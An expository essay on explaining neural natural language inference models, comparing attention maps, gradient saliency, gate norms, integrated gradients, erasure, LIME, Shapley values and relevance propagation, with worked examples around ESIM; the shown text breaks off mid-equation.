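# Visualising and explaining neural natural language inference models: attention, saliency and gates compared with earlier techniques

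## What does a neural inference model compute, and what inside it can be displayed?

In natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, a program receives two sentences, a *premise* that it takes as true and a *hypothesis*. It labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* otherwise. Researchers took up the task largely as a test of language understanding, reasoning that a program could hardly label such pairs correctly without some representation of what the sentences mean.

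Neural networks came to dominate natural language inference after 2015, but it is hard to tell from the outside why a network returns the label it does. In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) proposed plotting how strongly the decision responds to intermediate quantities in the network. They claimed that these plots gave insights which earlier explanation techniques could not. Each plot shows some quantity that the network computes as it turns two sentences into a label, so assessing the claim takes some knowledge of that computation.

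Their main example sets one premise, "A kid is playing in the garden", against three hypotheses:

- "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" (contradiction)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family" (neutral)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden" (entailment)

The neutral hypothesis differs from the entailed one only in its last three words, which add a family that the premise does not mention. The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same kid at the same moment, since otherwise one kid could be napping while another plays.

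That convention comes from the data. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 labelled sentence pairs built from photo captions. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The shared scene was meant to settle cases such as a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if there was one boat. People still disagreed about some pairs: when four more people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, all five labels agreed for only 58% of them, though at least three agreed for 98%. Because the workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, their wording can reveal that label,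 which matters for any explanation of a model trained on these pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for MultiNLI, a harder corpus of 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

### The LSTM and its gates

The model that Ghaeini and colleagues examined consists largely of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. Each word enters as an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that stands for it, and the network carries a second vector, the memory cell, along from word to word. Three *gates* control what happens to the memory. In the version that Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, set out, the computation at word $k$, with embedding $x_k$, is:

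$$
\begin{aligned}
i_k &= \sigma(W^i x_k + V^i h_{k-1} + b^i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_k &= \sigma(W^f x_k + V^f h_{k-1} + b^f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_k &= \sigma(W^o x_k + V^o h_{k-1} + b^o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
c_k &= f_k \odot c_{k-1} + i_k \odot \tanh(W^c x_k + V^c h_{k-1} + b^c) && \text{(memory cell)}\\
h_k &= o_k \odot \tanh(c_k) && \text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate therefore has a value between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the memory, which controls how much passes through. The input gate sets how much of the current word enters the memory, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h_k$, the vector that later parts of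 the model receive.

The forget gate has a misleading name, because a value near 1 means the memory keeps its contents. If one of the gate's entries stays at 0.9 for five words, about 59% of the memory's original value in that dimension remains ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Every gate depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so the same word can produce different gate values in different sentences.

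### ESIM, stage by stage

*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) combined LSTMs with attention in the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which reached 88.0% accuracy on SNLI. Many of the strongest NLI models of the next two years were variants of ESIM, so Ghaeini and colleagues chose it for their case study.

**Encoding.** Let the premise have words $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and the hypothesis words $v_1,\dots,v_m$. A bidirectional LSTM processes each sentence separately, with one LSTM running from left to right and another from right to left. Joining their hidden states at each word gives $\hat u_i$ for the premise and $\hat v_j$ for the hypothesis. Each vector also reflects the surrounding words, so a heat map cell labelled "playing" and "nap" compares the two words in context.

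**Alignment.** ESIM then compares every premise word with every hypothesis word by a dot product, multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results:

$$e_{ij} = \hat u_i \cdot \hat v_j$$

This *alignment score* can be any number, positive or negative. A softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive and sum to 1. It raises the constant $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. ESIM does this in both directions, across the hypothesis for each premise word (the weights $\alpha$) and across the premise for each hypothesis word (the weights $\beta$):

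$$
\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\exp(e_{i1}) + \dots + \exp(e_{im})}, \qquad
\beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\exp(e_{1j}) + \dots + \exp(e_{nj})}
$$

It then uses the weights to mix the other sentence's vectors:

$$
\tilde u_i = \alpha_{i1}\hat v_1 + \dots + \alpha_{im}\hat v_m, \qquad
\tilde v_j = \beta_{1j}\hat u_1 + \dots + \beta_{nj}\hat u_n
$$

The vector $\tilde u_i$ summarises the parts of the hypothesis that best match premise word $i$. If a premise word has alignment scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the words of a three-word hypothesis, its attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights, so a map of attention weights and a map of alignment scores can look different for the same pair of sentences.

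**Comparison.** For each premise word the model sets the word's own vector beside its matched summary, together with their difference and their entry-by-entry product:

$$d_i = \hat u_i - \tilde u_i, \qquad r_i = \hat u_i \odot \tilde u_i, \qquad a_i = [\hat u_i;\ \tilde u_i;\ d_i;\ r_i]$$

The model processes hypothesis words in the same way. Chen and colleagues expected the difference and the product to sharpen relations such as contradiction, and accuracy fell to 87.0% when they removed both. A small feedforward layer then compresses each of these long vectors.

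**Inference and classification.** Another bidirectional LSTM, the *inference LSTM*, runs over the compressed vectors of each sentence. Its gates use the same equations as those of the encoding LSTM but operate on the results of comparing the two sentences. Pooling takes the average and the maximum of its hidden states over the words, so sentences of any length yield a vector of fixed size. A classifier turns that vector into three numbers, one per label, and a final softmax converts them into probabilities.

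Chen and colleagues also tested how much the other stages matter. Accuracy fell to 87.2% without the attention that summarises the hypothesis for each premise word, and to 86.5% without the attention in the opposite direction. Replacing the encoding LSTM with a plain feedforward network lowered accuracy the most, by 1.7 points. These losses are modest, but each reduced model was trained separately and could learn to compensate for the missing part. The results are a reason for caution about any display that covers only one stage.

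Transformers, which use attention and have no recurrent memory, have since overtaken LSTM models. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) reports 90.6% on MultiNLI for the transformer RoBERTa-large, compared with the 72.2% that Williams and colleagues got from ESIM. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) describes the further move to large language models that receive the task as a prompt. NLI is now often used to check what such models write. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) splits a generated text into single claims and tests each against the source document with an NLI classifier. A detector used in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies an NLI classifier to repeated answers from the same model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of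 hallucination.

### The class score and its derivative

Displaying alignment scores or gates shows their values, but not whether those values mattered to the label. Derivatives address whether they mattered. The *class score* $S(y)$ is the number that the model computes for the label $y$ it predicts. If the sentences and trained weights stay fixed, raising one number inside the model, such as the alignment score between "playing" and "nap", by 0.01 slightly changes everything computed from it. If $S(y)$ goes from 4.00 to 4.02, the ratio of its change to the change in the alignment score is 2. The *derivative* is the value this ratio approaches as the change in the alignment score shrinks towards zero. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes the derivatives for all the internal numbers in a single backward pass.

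The idea of using this as an explanation came from computer vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular input $x_0$ a straight line approximates it:

$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}(x - x_0)$$

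The derivative then takes the place of the weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to word embeddings in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, and Ghaeini and colleagues applied it to alignment scores and gates. In each case, the *saliency* of a quantity $x$ is the absolute value of the derivative, $\left|\partial S(y)/\partial x\right|$.

Because a saliency map drops the sign, it does not distinguish an alignment that supports the decision from one that counts against it. The approximation is also local. A score may hardly respond to a tiny change in a word's embedding even though deleting the word would change the label. Li and colleagues themselves call first derivatives a rough approximation.

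The quantity $S(y)$ can mean either the raw score or the probability after the last softmax. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score when they generated images to fit a class, because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In a saliency map, however, the raw score makes an alignment count as salient even if it raises all three class scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and the decision unchanged. Using the probability avoids this, but its derivatives shrink towards zero when one class has a probability close to 1. Ghaeini and colleagues define $S(y)$ only as the score of the decision and do not specify which they used.

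### What there is to display, and how much of it

The garden premise has seven words and the nap hypothesis has nine. For this pair, an ESIM with 300-dimensional embeddings and LSTM states, the size Chen and colleagues used, produces the following quantities.

| Quantity | Belongs to | Numbers for each | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | a word | 300 | 4,800 |
| Hidden states, encoding LSTM | a word | 600 | 9,600 |
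| Gates, encoding LSTM | a word | 1,800 | 28,800 |
| Alignment scores | a pair of words | 1 | 63 |
| Attention weights | a pair of words | 2 (one per direction) | 126 |
| Gates, inference LSTM | a word | 1,800 | 28,800 |
| Hidden states, inference LSTM | a word | 600 | 9,600 |
| Class scores | the sentence pair | 3 | 3 |

Alignment scores are well suited to display because each pair of words has one score, so the scores fill a grid of seven by nine cells. Their derivatives fill a grid of the same size. Each derivative covers both directions of attention, since the same $e_{ij}$ enters both softmaxes.

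Gates produce too many values to plot individually. With three gates, two reading directions and two LSTM layers, this one pair of short sentences yields 57,600 gate values in Ghaeini and colleagues' 300-dimensional model, ESIM-300, and 9,600 in their 50-dimensional model, ESIM-50. No single dimension has an agreed meaning that would justify plotting it alone. Ghaeini and colleagues reduced each gate at each word to its *norm*, a measure of the vector's overall size, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This leaves 12 gate norms per word, few enough to plot as curves along the sentence. They did the same with the gates' derivatives.

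Reducing a gate to its norm loses a good deal of information. A gate with 25 of its 50 entries fully open and the rest shut has a norm of 5, and so does a gate with all 50 entries at about 0.71, though the two would pass on very different information. Before 2018, Chen and colleagues had already shown attention maps for ESIM and the norms of the inference LSTM's input gates, to which Ghaeini and colleagues added the derivative.

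### Faithfulness and plausibility

A visualisation of a model's internal values can still mislead readers about why the model predicted a label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that authors often conflate. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction.

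Suppose a model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis mentions sleep, whatever the premise says. It would label the nap example correctly. A faithful heat map would mark "nap" and nothing in the premise, which many readers would consider a poor explanation. A map that linked "playing" to "taking a nap" would look like an excellent explanation because it shows the conflict a person notices, but it would be wrong about this model.

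Even if an explanation helps people work better, it may not show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness to the user as a third property, separate from the other two.

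Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure how faithful an explanation is to a model's reasoning, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They think the claim that attention is inherently interpretable should be tested like any other, and cite the study by Ghaeini and colleagues as an example of work that regards attention this way. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, but do not expect perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

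## What could earlier explanation techniques show?

Before 2018, researchers mostly used attention maps and attribution methods to see inside neural inference models. Attention maps showed which words of the two sentences the model compared, but not how those comparisons affected the label. Attribution methods connected words to the label but scored each word separately, even though an inference label depends on how the words of one sentence relate to those of the other. Ghaeini and colleagues set out to show how the model's comparisons between words affected the label.

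### Systems that people could read directly

Some older systems needed no separate explanation method. A linear classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, so anyone can look up how much a feature contributed. Bowman and colleagues' linear classifier reached 78.2% accuracy on SNLI, slightly more than the 77.6% of their LSTM. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, list its features, which included word overlap, the difference in length, single words, and pairs made of one word from each sentence. The pair "playing" and "nap" could therefore have its own weight for contradiction, but that weight would be the same wherever the pair appeared, whether the kid or the dog was napping. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also point out that nobody can follow a prediction when hundreds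 or thousands of features contribute to it.

Other systems explicitly aligned the words of the two sentences, or tried to prove the hypothesis. Wang and Jiang mention work of both kinds from 2008 and 2009, including proofs in *natural logic*, which operates on ordinary sentences instead of translating them into formulas. Such a proof turns the premise into the hypothesis by small edits and tracks how each edit affects the truth of the sentence. If "A kid is playing in the garden" is true, it must still be true after "in the garden" is deleted, but it may be false after "with her family" is added. The list of edits is a faithful explanation because the system uses only those edits to reach its answer.

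Rule-based systems failed on whatever their rules left out. Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, gives the example of a system that contains the fact of who someone's grandfather is but cannot name their grandpa, because no rule connects the two words. Learned word vectors capture such similarities easily, but they make it hard to determine why the model gave a particular answer.

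### Attention maps

Attention seemed to restore some of the lost readability, since it produces something that looks like a word alignment. Rocktäschel and colleagues used one LSTM for the premise and another for the hypothesis, starting the second from the final memory of the first. For each hypothesis word $j$, their model weighs all the premise words. With $h_i$ for the hidden states of the premise and $h'_j$ for those of the hypothesis, it computes

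$$
\begin{aligned}
e_{ij} &= w \cdot \tanh(W^y h_i + W^h h'_j + W^r r_{j-1})\\
r_j &= \beta_{1j}h_1 + \dots + \beta_{nj}h_n + \tanh(W^t r_{j-1})\\
h^* &= \tanh(W^p r_m + W^x h'_m)
\end{aligned}
$$

The attention weights $\beta_{ij}$ come from a softmax over the premise words, as in ESIM. The vector $r_j$ summarises the premise in relation to the hypothesis so far. The classifier receives $h^*$, which combines the last summary with the last hidden state of the hypothesis.

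Plotting the weights gives a grid with one cell per pair of words. In the published grids, "trashcan" lines up with "garbage can", "kids" with both "boy" and "girl", and "snow" with "outside". The weights largely skip a relative clause about a rope, which is irrelevant to the label. Rocktäschel and colleagues chose these examples by hand from ten randomly drawn validation pairs for each model, so the grids show attention at its best but not how often it works this well. When two sentences were unrelated, the weights concentrated on function words.

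They also warned readers to interpret the weights with care, because the last equation lets the model bypass attention. The state $h'_m$ already carries information about the premise from the first LSTM's memory. A version of the model with only this route reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for word-by-word attention. The bypass could evidently support most of the correct answers, and an attention map does not show how much the model used it for a given pair.

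Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, removed the LSTMs altogether. Their model has three steps:

- **Attend.** A small network $F$ transforms each word embedding, and the alignment score is the dot product of the results, $e_{ij} = F(a_i)\cdot F(b_j)$.
- **Compare.** A second network takes each word together with the weighted summary of its counterparts in the other sentence.
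- **Aggregate.** The model adds up the comparisons for each sentence and classifies the two sums.

The idea was that many pairs need only local comparisons. If Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to infer "Bob is awake", and matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to reject "It is sunny outside". The basic version reached 86.3% on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, about a tenth as many as the previous best model. Its alignment scores are also easier to interpret than ESIM's, since a cell labelled "playing" and "nap" compares those two words without their context. But the comparison step receives each word's own vector as well, so "nap" could raise the score for contradiction whatever it aligned with.

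This model's errors illustrate how little a good alignment reveals about whether the answer is right. Given the premise "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain", it labelled "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as entailed. Almost every content word in the hypothesis has an obvious partner in the premise, so the model could align the words sensibly and still give the wrong answer. All the models that Parikh and colleagues compared also judged that a woman who closes her eyes while playing the cello "has her eyes open".

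Wang and Jiang's plots show the same difficulty in correctly labelled pairs. The plots compare the premise "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow" with three hypotheses. In the entailed hypothesis, "animal" aligns with "dog" and "toy" with "Frisbee". In the neutral one, "pet" aligns with "dog". In the contradiction, which is about a cat washing its face, "cat" aligns with "dog" and the washing with "jumping".

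The model needs to align "cat" with "dog", even though they are different animals, because its later stages can detect that difference only if the two words are compared. The attention weights for "cat" must sum to 1, so the model has to align it with something in the premise, and "dog" is the closest counterpart. An alignment therefore shows that two words are worth comparing, but not the result of the comparison. For example, "animal", "pet" and "cat" all align with "dog", in sentence pairs with three different labels.

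Wang and Jiang also added an artificial word, NULL, to the premise, so that hypothesis words without a counterpart could align with it. They suggest that content words aligned with NULL make entailment less likely. This still does not separate contradiction from neutral, since "whiskers" aligned with NULL in the contradiction pair and "owner" did in the neutral pair. They then examined the gates of the model's LSTM to find out what the model did with its comparisons.

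In *Syntax-based Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Qiu and Huang (2016) spread attention over the branches of a syntax tree instead of single words. "Autumn" could then align with the whole phrase "fallen leaves", and did so more strongly than with "fallen" or "leaves" alone. They called the result more interpretable. It does describe the alignment better, but it gives no more information about the effect on the label than a map of single words. After 2018, researchers began a separate dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

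### Word saliency

Derivatives of a label's score can be used to make a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects that score. Simonyan and colleagues could check whether their maps for images pointed to the right place, because the labelled object has a location in the image. They combined the maps with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects, and failed on 46.4% of the test images in a localisation contest. The winner failed on 29.9%, but had trained on the locations of objects, while Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on labels. There is no comparable box around the words that a sentence's label depends on, so the first studies of language had to judge saliency maps by eye.

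Li and colleagues computed the saliency of every dimension of each word's embedding and plotted the values as a heat map with one row per word. Averaging a row or taking its norm gives a single score for the word.

Li and colleagues compared three sentiment classifiers: a recurrent network without gates, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. For "I hate the movie", all three gave "hate" the highest saliency, and the bidirectional LSTM gave almost none to the other words. The method failed on a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the network without gates, nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause, yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative. When run on the second clause alone, the network confidently labelled it positive, so the negative label for the full sentence must have come from "I hate the movie".

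Saliency measures only the effect of small changes to a word, so it can miss a word that affects the output so strongly that small changes to it no longer matter.

Readers also have to work out for themselves why a word is salient. Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, applied the method to a classifier of polite requests on Wikipedia. In one request, "please" and "could you" had some saliency, but "help" had far more. They attributed this to the nature of Wikipedia requests, where asking for help reduces social distance, an explanation that may be right but can't be checked from the saliency map.

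For inference, the larger limitation of word saliency is that it scores single words rather than pairs. It can mark "nap" but can't show which premise word "nap" conflicts with. Li and colleagues did get a grid of scores from the method when they studied a network that reproduces its input sentence word by word. Each output word is a separate prediction, so they could take derivatives for each one and recover an alignment between output and input. An inference model makes a single prediction for two whole sentences, so the same procedure yields only one score per word.

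### From slopes to contributions

A simple improvement is to multiply the derivative by the input. For a word whose embedding has entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$, this gives

$$
x_1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \dots + x_d\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_d}
$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Unlike saliency, it keeps the sign. In a linear model the estimate is exact.

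In a deep network, a derivative-based score still depends on the slope at one point, which may be zero. A ReLU, a common unit, outputs zero for any negative input, so its slope there is zero, even though being off can carry information. LSTM gates have a milder form of this problem. The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 where a gate is half open, but only about 0.01 where the gate's value is 0.99. A word that pushes a gate almost fully open may determine what the memory keeps, even though its derivative through that gate is close to zero.

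Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this *saturation* problem with a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the derivative is 0, so both saliency and gradient times input assign zero to the function's only input.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, collects derivatives along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the *baseline* $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

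$$
\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha
$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property known as *completeness*. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at 20 to 300 points along the path.

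Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. It showed that the classifier associated "how many" with a numeric answer, as expected, but also associated the name "charles" with a yes-or-no answer. The second association was a quirk of the training data and would not belong in a sensible rule.

Completeness guarantees that the attributions have the right sum, but how that sum is divided among the words depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all the embeddings to zero, which corresponds to no actual sentence. They also advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. An inference model that outputs probabilities cannot fully meet this condition, because its three probabilities sum to 1 even for an empty pair. At least one label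 therefore has a baseline probability of a third or more, and the attributions for that label explain only the difference between its baseline probability and its final one.

### Erasure

A more direct way to measure what a word contributed is to take it out and run the model again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed this partly because they thought saliency relied too heavily on treating the score as linear. They take the negative log of the probability that the model gives the correct label, $L = -\log P$, and record its relative change when they erase a word $w$:

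$$
I(w) = \frac{L_{\text{without } w} - L}{L}
$$

A positive score means the model does worse without the word. Across the test sentences that contain it, "greatest" had an average score of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a recurrent network without gates. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky concluded that gates help a model focus on words that indicate sentiment.

Part of that difference could come from how confident the models are, because the formula divides by $L$. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, its importance is about 9.5. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is slightly larger, but gives an importance of only 0.36. A more confident model therefore tends to have larger scores for the same change in probability.

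Negative values helped to find errors. In one review, the writer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this". Erasing "enjoying" made the bidirectional LSTM more accurate, which suggests that the model had taken the word at face value.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Checking every set is feasible only for short texts, because even the 16 words of the garden premise and the nap hypothesis have 65,536 subsets. For hotel reviews averaging 120 words, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose the words, rewarding it for changing the label with few deletions.

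Erasure works on internal values as well as words. In models that used GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, erasing dimension 31 greatly reduced performance on almost every task. When the researchers removed that dimension and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant, and removing both before training did not reduce performance. Both dimensions correlate with how common a word is. Erasure had correctly identified what the trained model relied on, but a model could learn the task without it.

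Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had already measured the importance of hidden units in intermediate layers and noted that erasure could apply to models with attention, though they did not try it on the alignments of an inference model. Their work also narrows the claim of novelty by Ghaeini and colleagues, who write that saliency had been used only to study word embeddings. That may still be true of derivatives in language processing.

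Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection about altered images. Derivatives avoid the problem. In natural language inference, a deletion can also change the correct answer. Deleting "with her family" from the neutral garden hypothesis turns it into the entailed one, so a good model should change its label. Deleting only "family" leaves the hypothesis ending in "with her", and it is unclear what a good model should do.

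### The same words ranked differently

A small invented model shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that each word has a single number instead of an embedding, and that the score for contradiction depends on three words of the nap hypothesis:

$$
S = 4\min(x_{\text{nap}}, 1) + x_{\text{taking}} + 3x_{\text{garden}}
$$

The first term rises with $x_{\text{nap}}$ until $x_{\text{nap}}$ reaches 1, then stays flat. With values of 2 for "nap", 1 for "taking" and 0.2 for "garden", the score $S$ is 5.6. Erasure here means setting a word's value to zero and recording how far $S$ falls. Integrated gradients also uses zero as its baseline.

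| Word | Value | Saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| taking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| garden | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Saliency ranks "garden" first and "nap" last, while erasure gives the reverse order. "Nap" has no saliency because its term is saturated. Changing its value from 2 to 2.01 has no effect, but removing it lowers the score by 4 points. "Garden" has a steep slope but a small value, so erasing it lowers the score only a little. Gradient times input corrects for the small value but not for the saturation, so it ranks "taking" first.

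All the columns are calculated correctly. Saliency measures the effect of slightly changing part of the input, while erasure measures the effect of removing it. Someone who asks why the model predicted contradiction probably wants to know the effect of removal, so erasure is the better choice in this case.

Erasure also fails when words duplicate each other. Suppose the hypothesis also contained "asleep", with a value of 2, and the first term became $4\min(x_{\text{nap}} + x_{\text{asleep}}, 1)$. Deleting either word alone would leave the score unchanged, so erasure would give both an importance of zero, although together they account for 4 points. Integrated gradients would give each word 2 points.

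### LIME, Shapley values and relevance propagation

Deleting words in many combinations gives a fuller picture than deleting them singly. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, switches random sets of words off, records the model's prediction for each altered text, and fits a small linear model to the results:

$$
\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2
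$$

Here $f(z)$ is the prediction for an altered text $z$, the vector $z'$ records which words are still present, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to texts close to the original. LIME outputs a short list of words with positive or negative weights. Because it needs only predictions, it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the original text.

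*Shapley values* come from the theory of how to share costs and gains. Starting from the baseline, one adds the words one at a time and records how much each changes the score. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For "nap" and "asleep" in the duplicate example, whichever comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 2. Sixteen words have about 21 trillion orders, so practical versions such as SHAP use samples or approximations. Other methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Each input then has a Shapley value of one half, while integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

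These methods still give one score per word, which is a serious limitation for inference. Suppose the model's score rises by 4 only if the premise contains "playing" and the hypothesis contains "nap". Each word gets a Shapley value of 2, but two words would also get 2 each if either alone were enough to raise the score by 4. Integrated gradients also give 2 and 2 in both cases if the score depends on the product of the two words' values. A reader therefore cannot use these numbers to tell a conflict between the sentences from a redundancy within one of them. Sundararajan and colleagues state that integrated gradients do not address interactions between inputs.

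*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides the credit inside the network instead. It starts with the class score and works backwards, splitting each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\,R_j
$$

The signal from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is the activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ij}$. If a unit with relevance 6 received signals of 2 and 1, it passes relevance of 4 and 2 back to the units that sent them. Repeating this down to the embeddings gives each word a signed score.

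Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, if the calculation includes the bias terms. The proof does not cover LSTMs, whose gates are curved functions that multiply other signals. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, avoids the zero slopes by propagating each unit's difference from its value on a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can give different attributions to two networks that return identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on how each network arranges the computation. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose, since someone studying what happens inside a particular network may want the scores to reflect that arrangement.

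### What is still in use

Researchers still use most of these techniques on newer models than the ones they were designed for. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), covers versions of LIME and SHAP for the transformer BERT, tools that display its attention, and a saliency analysis of how GPT-2 and InstructGPT use the examples in a prompt. Some of the old difficulties remain. Palikhe and colleagues note that LIME's word weights need not add up to the model's output, that the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of words, and that researchers still have no settled way to represent a missing word.

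Later erasure methods remove a concept from a model's internal representation instead of a word from its input. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes suppressing a neuron's activation more strongly when its value is distinctive of the unwanted concept, and less when other concepts produce values in the same range. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, cautions that removal can appear complete when it is not. A linear classifier may no longer detect the concept in the edited representation, while traces in other units or later layers still affect the decision.

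## What does the gradient of attention add to an attention map?

To show how a model's word alignments affect its label, Ghaeini and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to each alignment score. For premise word $i$, hypothesis word $j$ and predicted label $y$, the *attention saliency* is

$$\left|\frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}}\right|$$

Ghaeini and colleagues apply this definition without expanding it. Expanding it for ESIM explains much of what their maps can show and some of what they can't show.

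### The derivative in ESIM

Suppose the alignment score $e_{ij}$ rises by a small amount $\delta$ while the hidden states $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ stay as they are. The softmax over the hypothesis then raises the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})\delta$. The weights for premise word $i$ must still sum to 1, so every other weight $\alpha_{ik}$ falls by $\alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ik}\delta$. Adding up these changes gives the movement of the summary $\tilde u_i$:

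$$
\frac{\partial \tilde u_i}{\partial e_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(\hat v_j - \tilde u_i)
$$

The summary moves slightly towards the vector of hypothesis word $j$. How much this affects the label depends on the later stages of the model, from the comparison step to the classifier. Let $g_i = \partial S/\partial \tilde u_i$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the summary, computed through all of these stages. The effect on the score is then $\alpha_{ij}\, g_i\cdot(\hat v_j - \tilde u_i)$.

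ESIM also uses the same alignment score in the opposite direction. With $g'_j = \partial S/\partial \tilde v_j$, the full derivative is

$$
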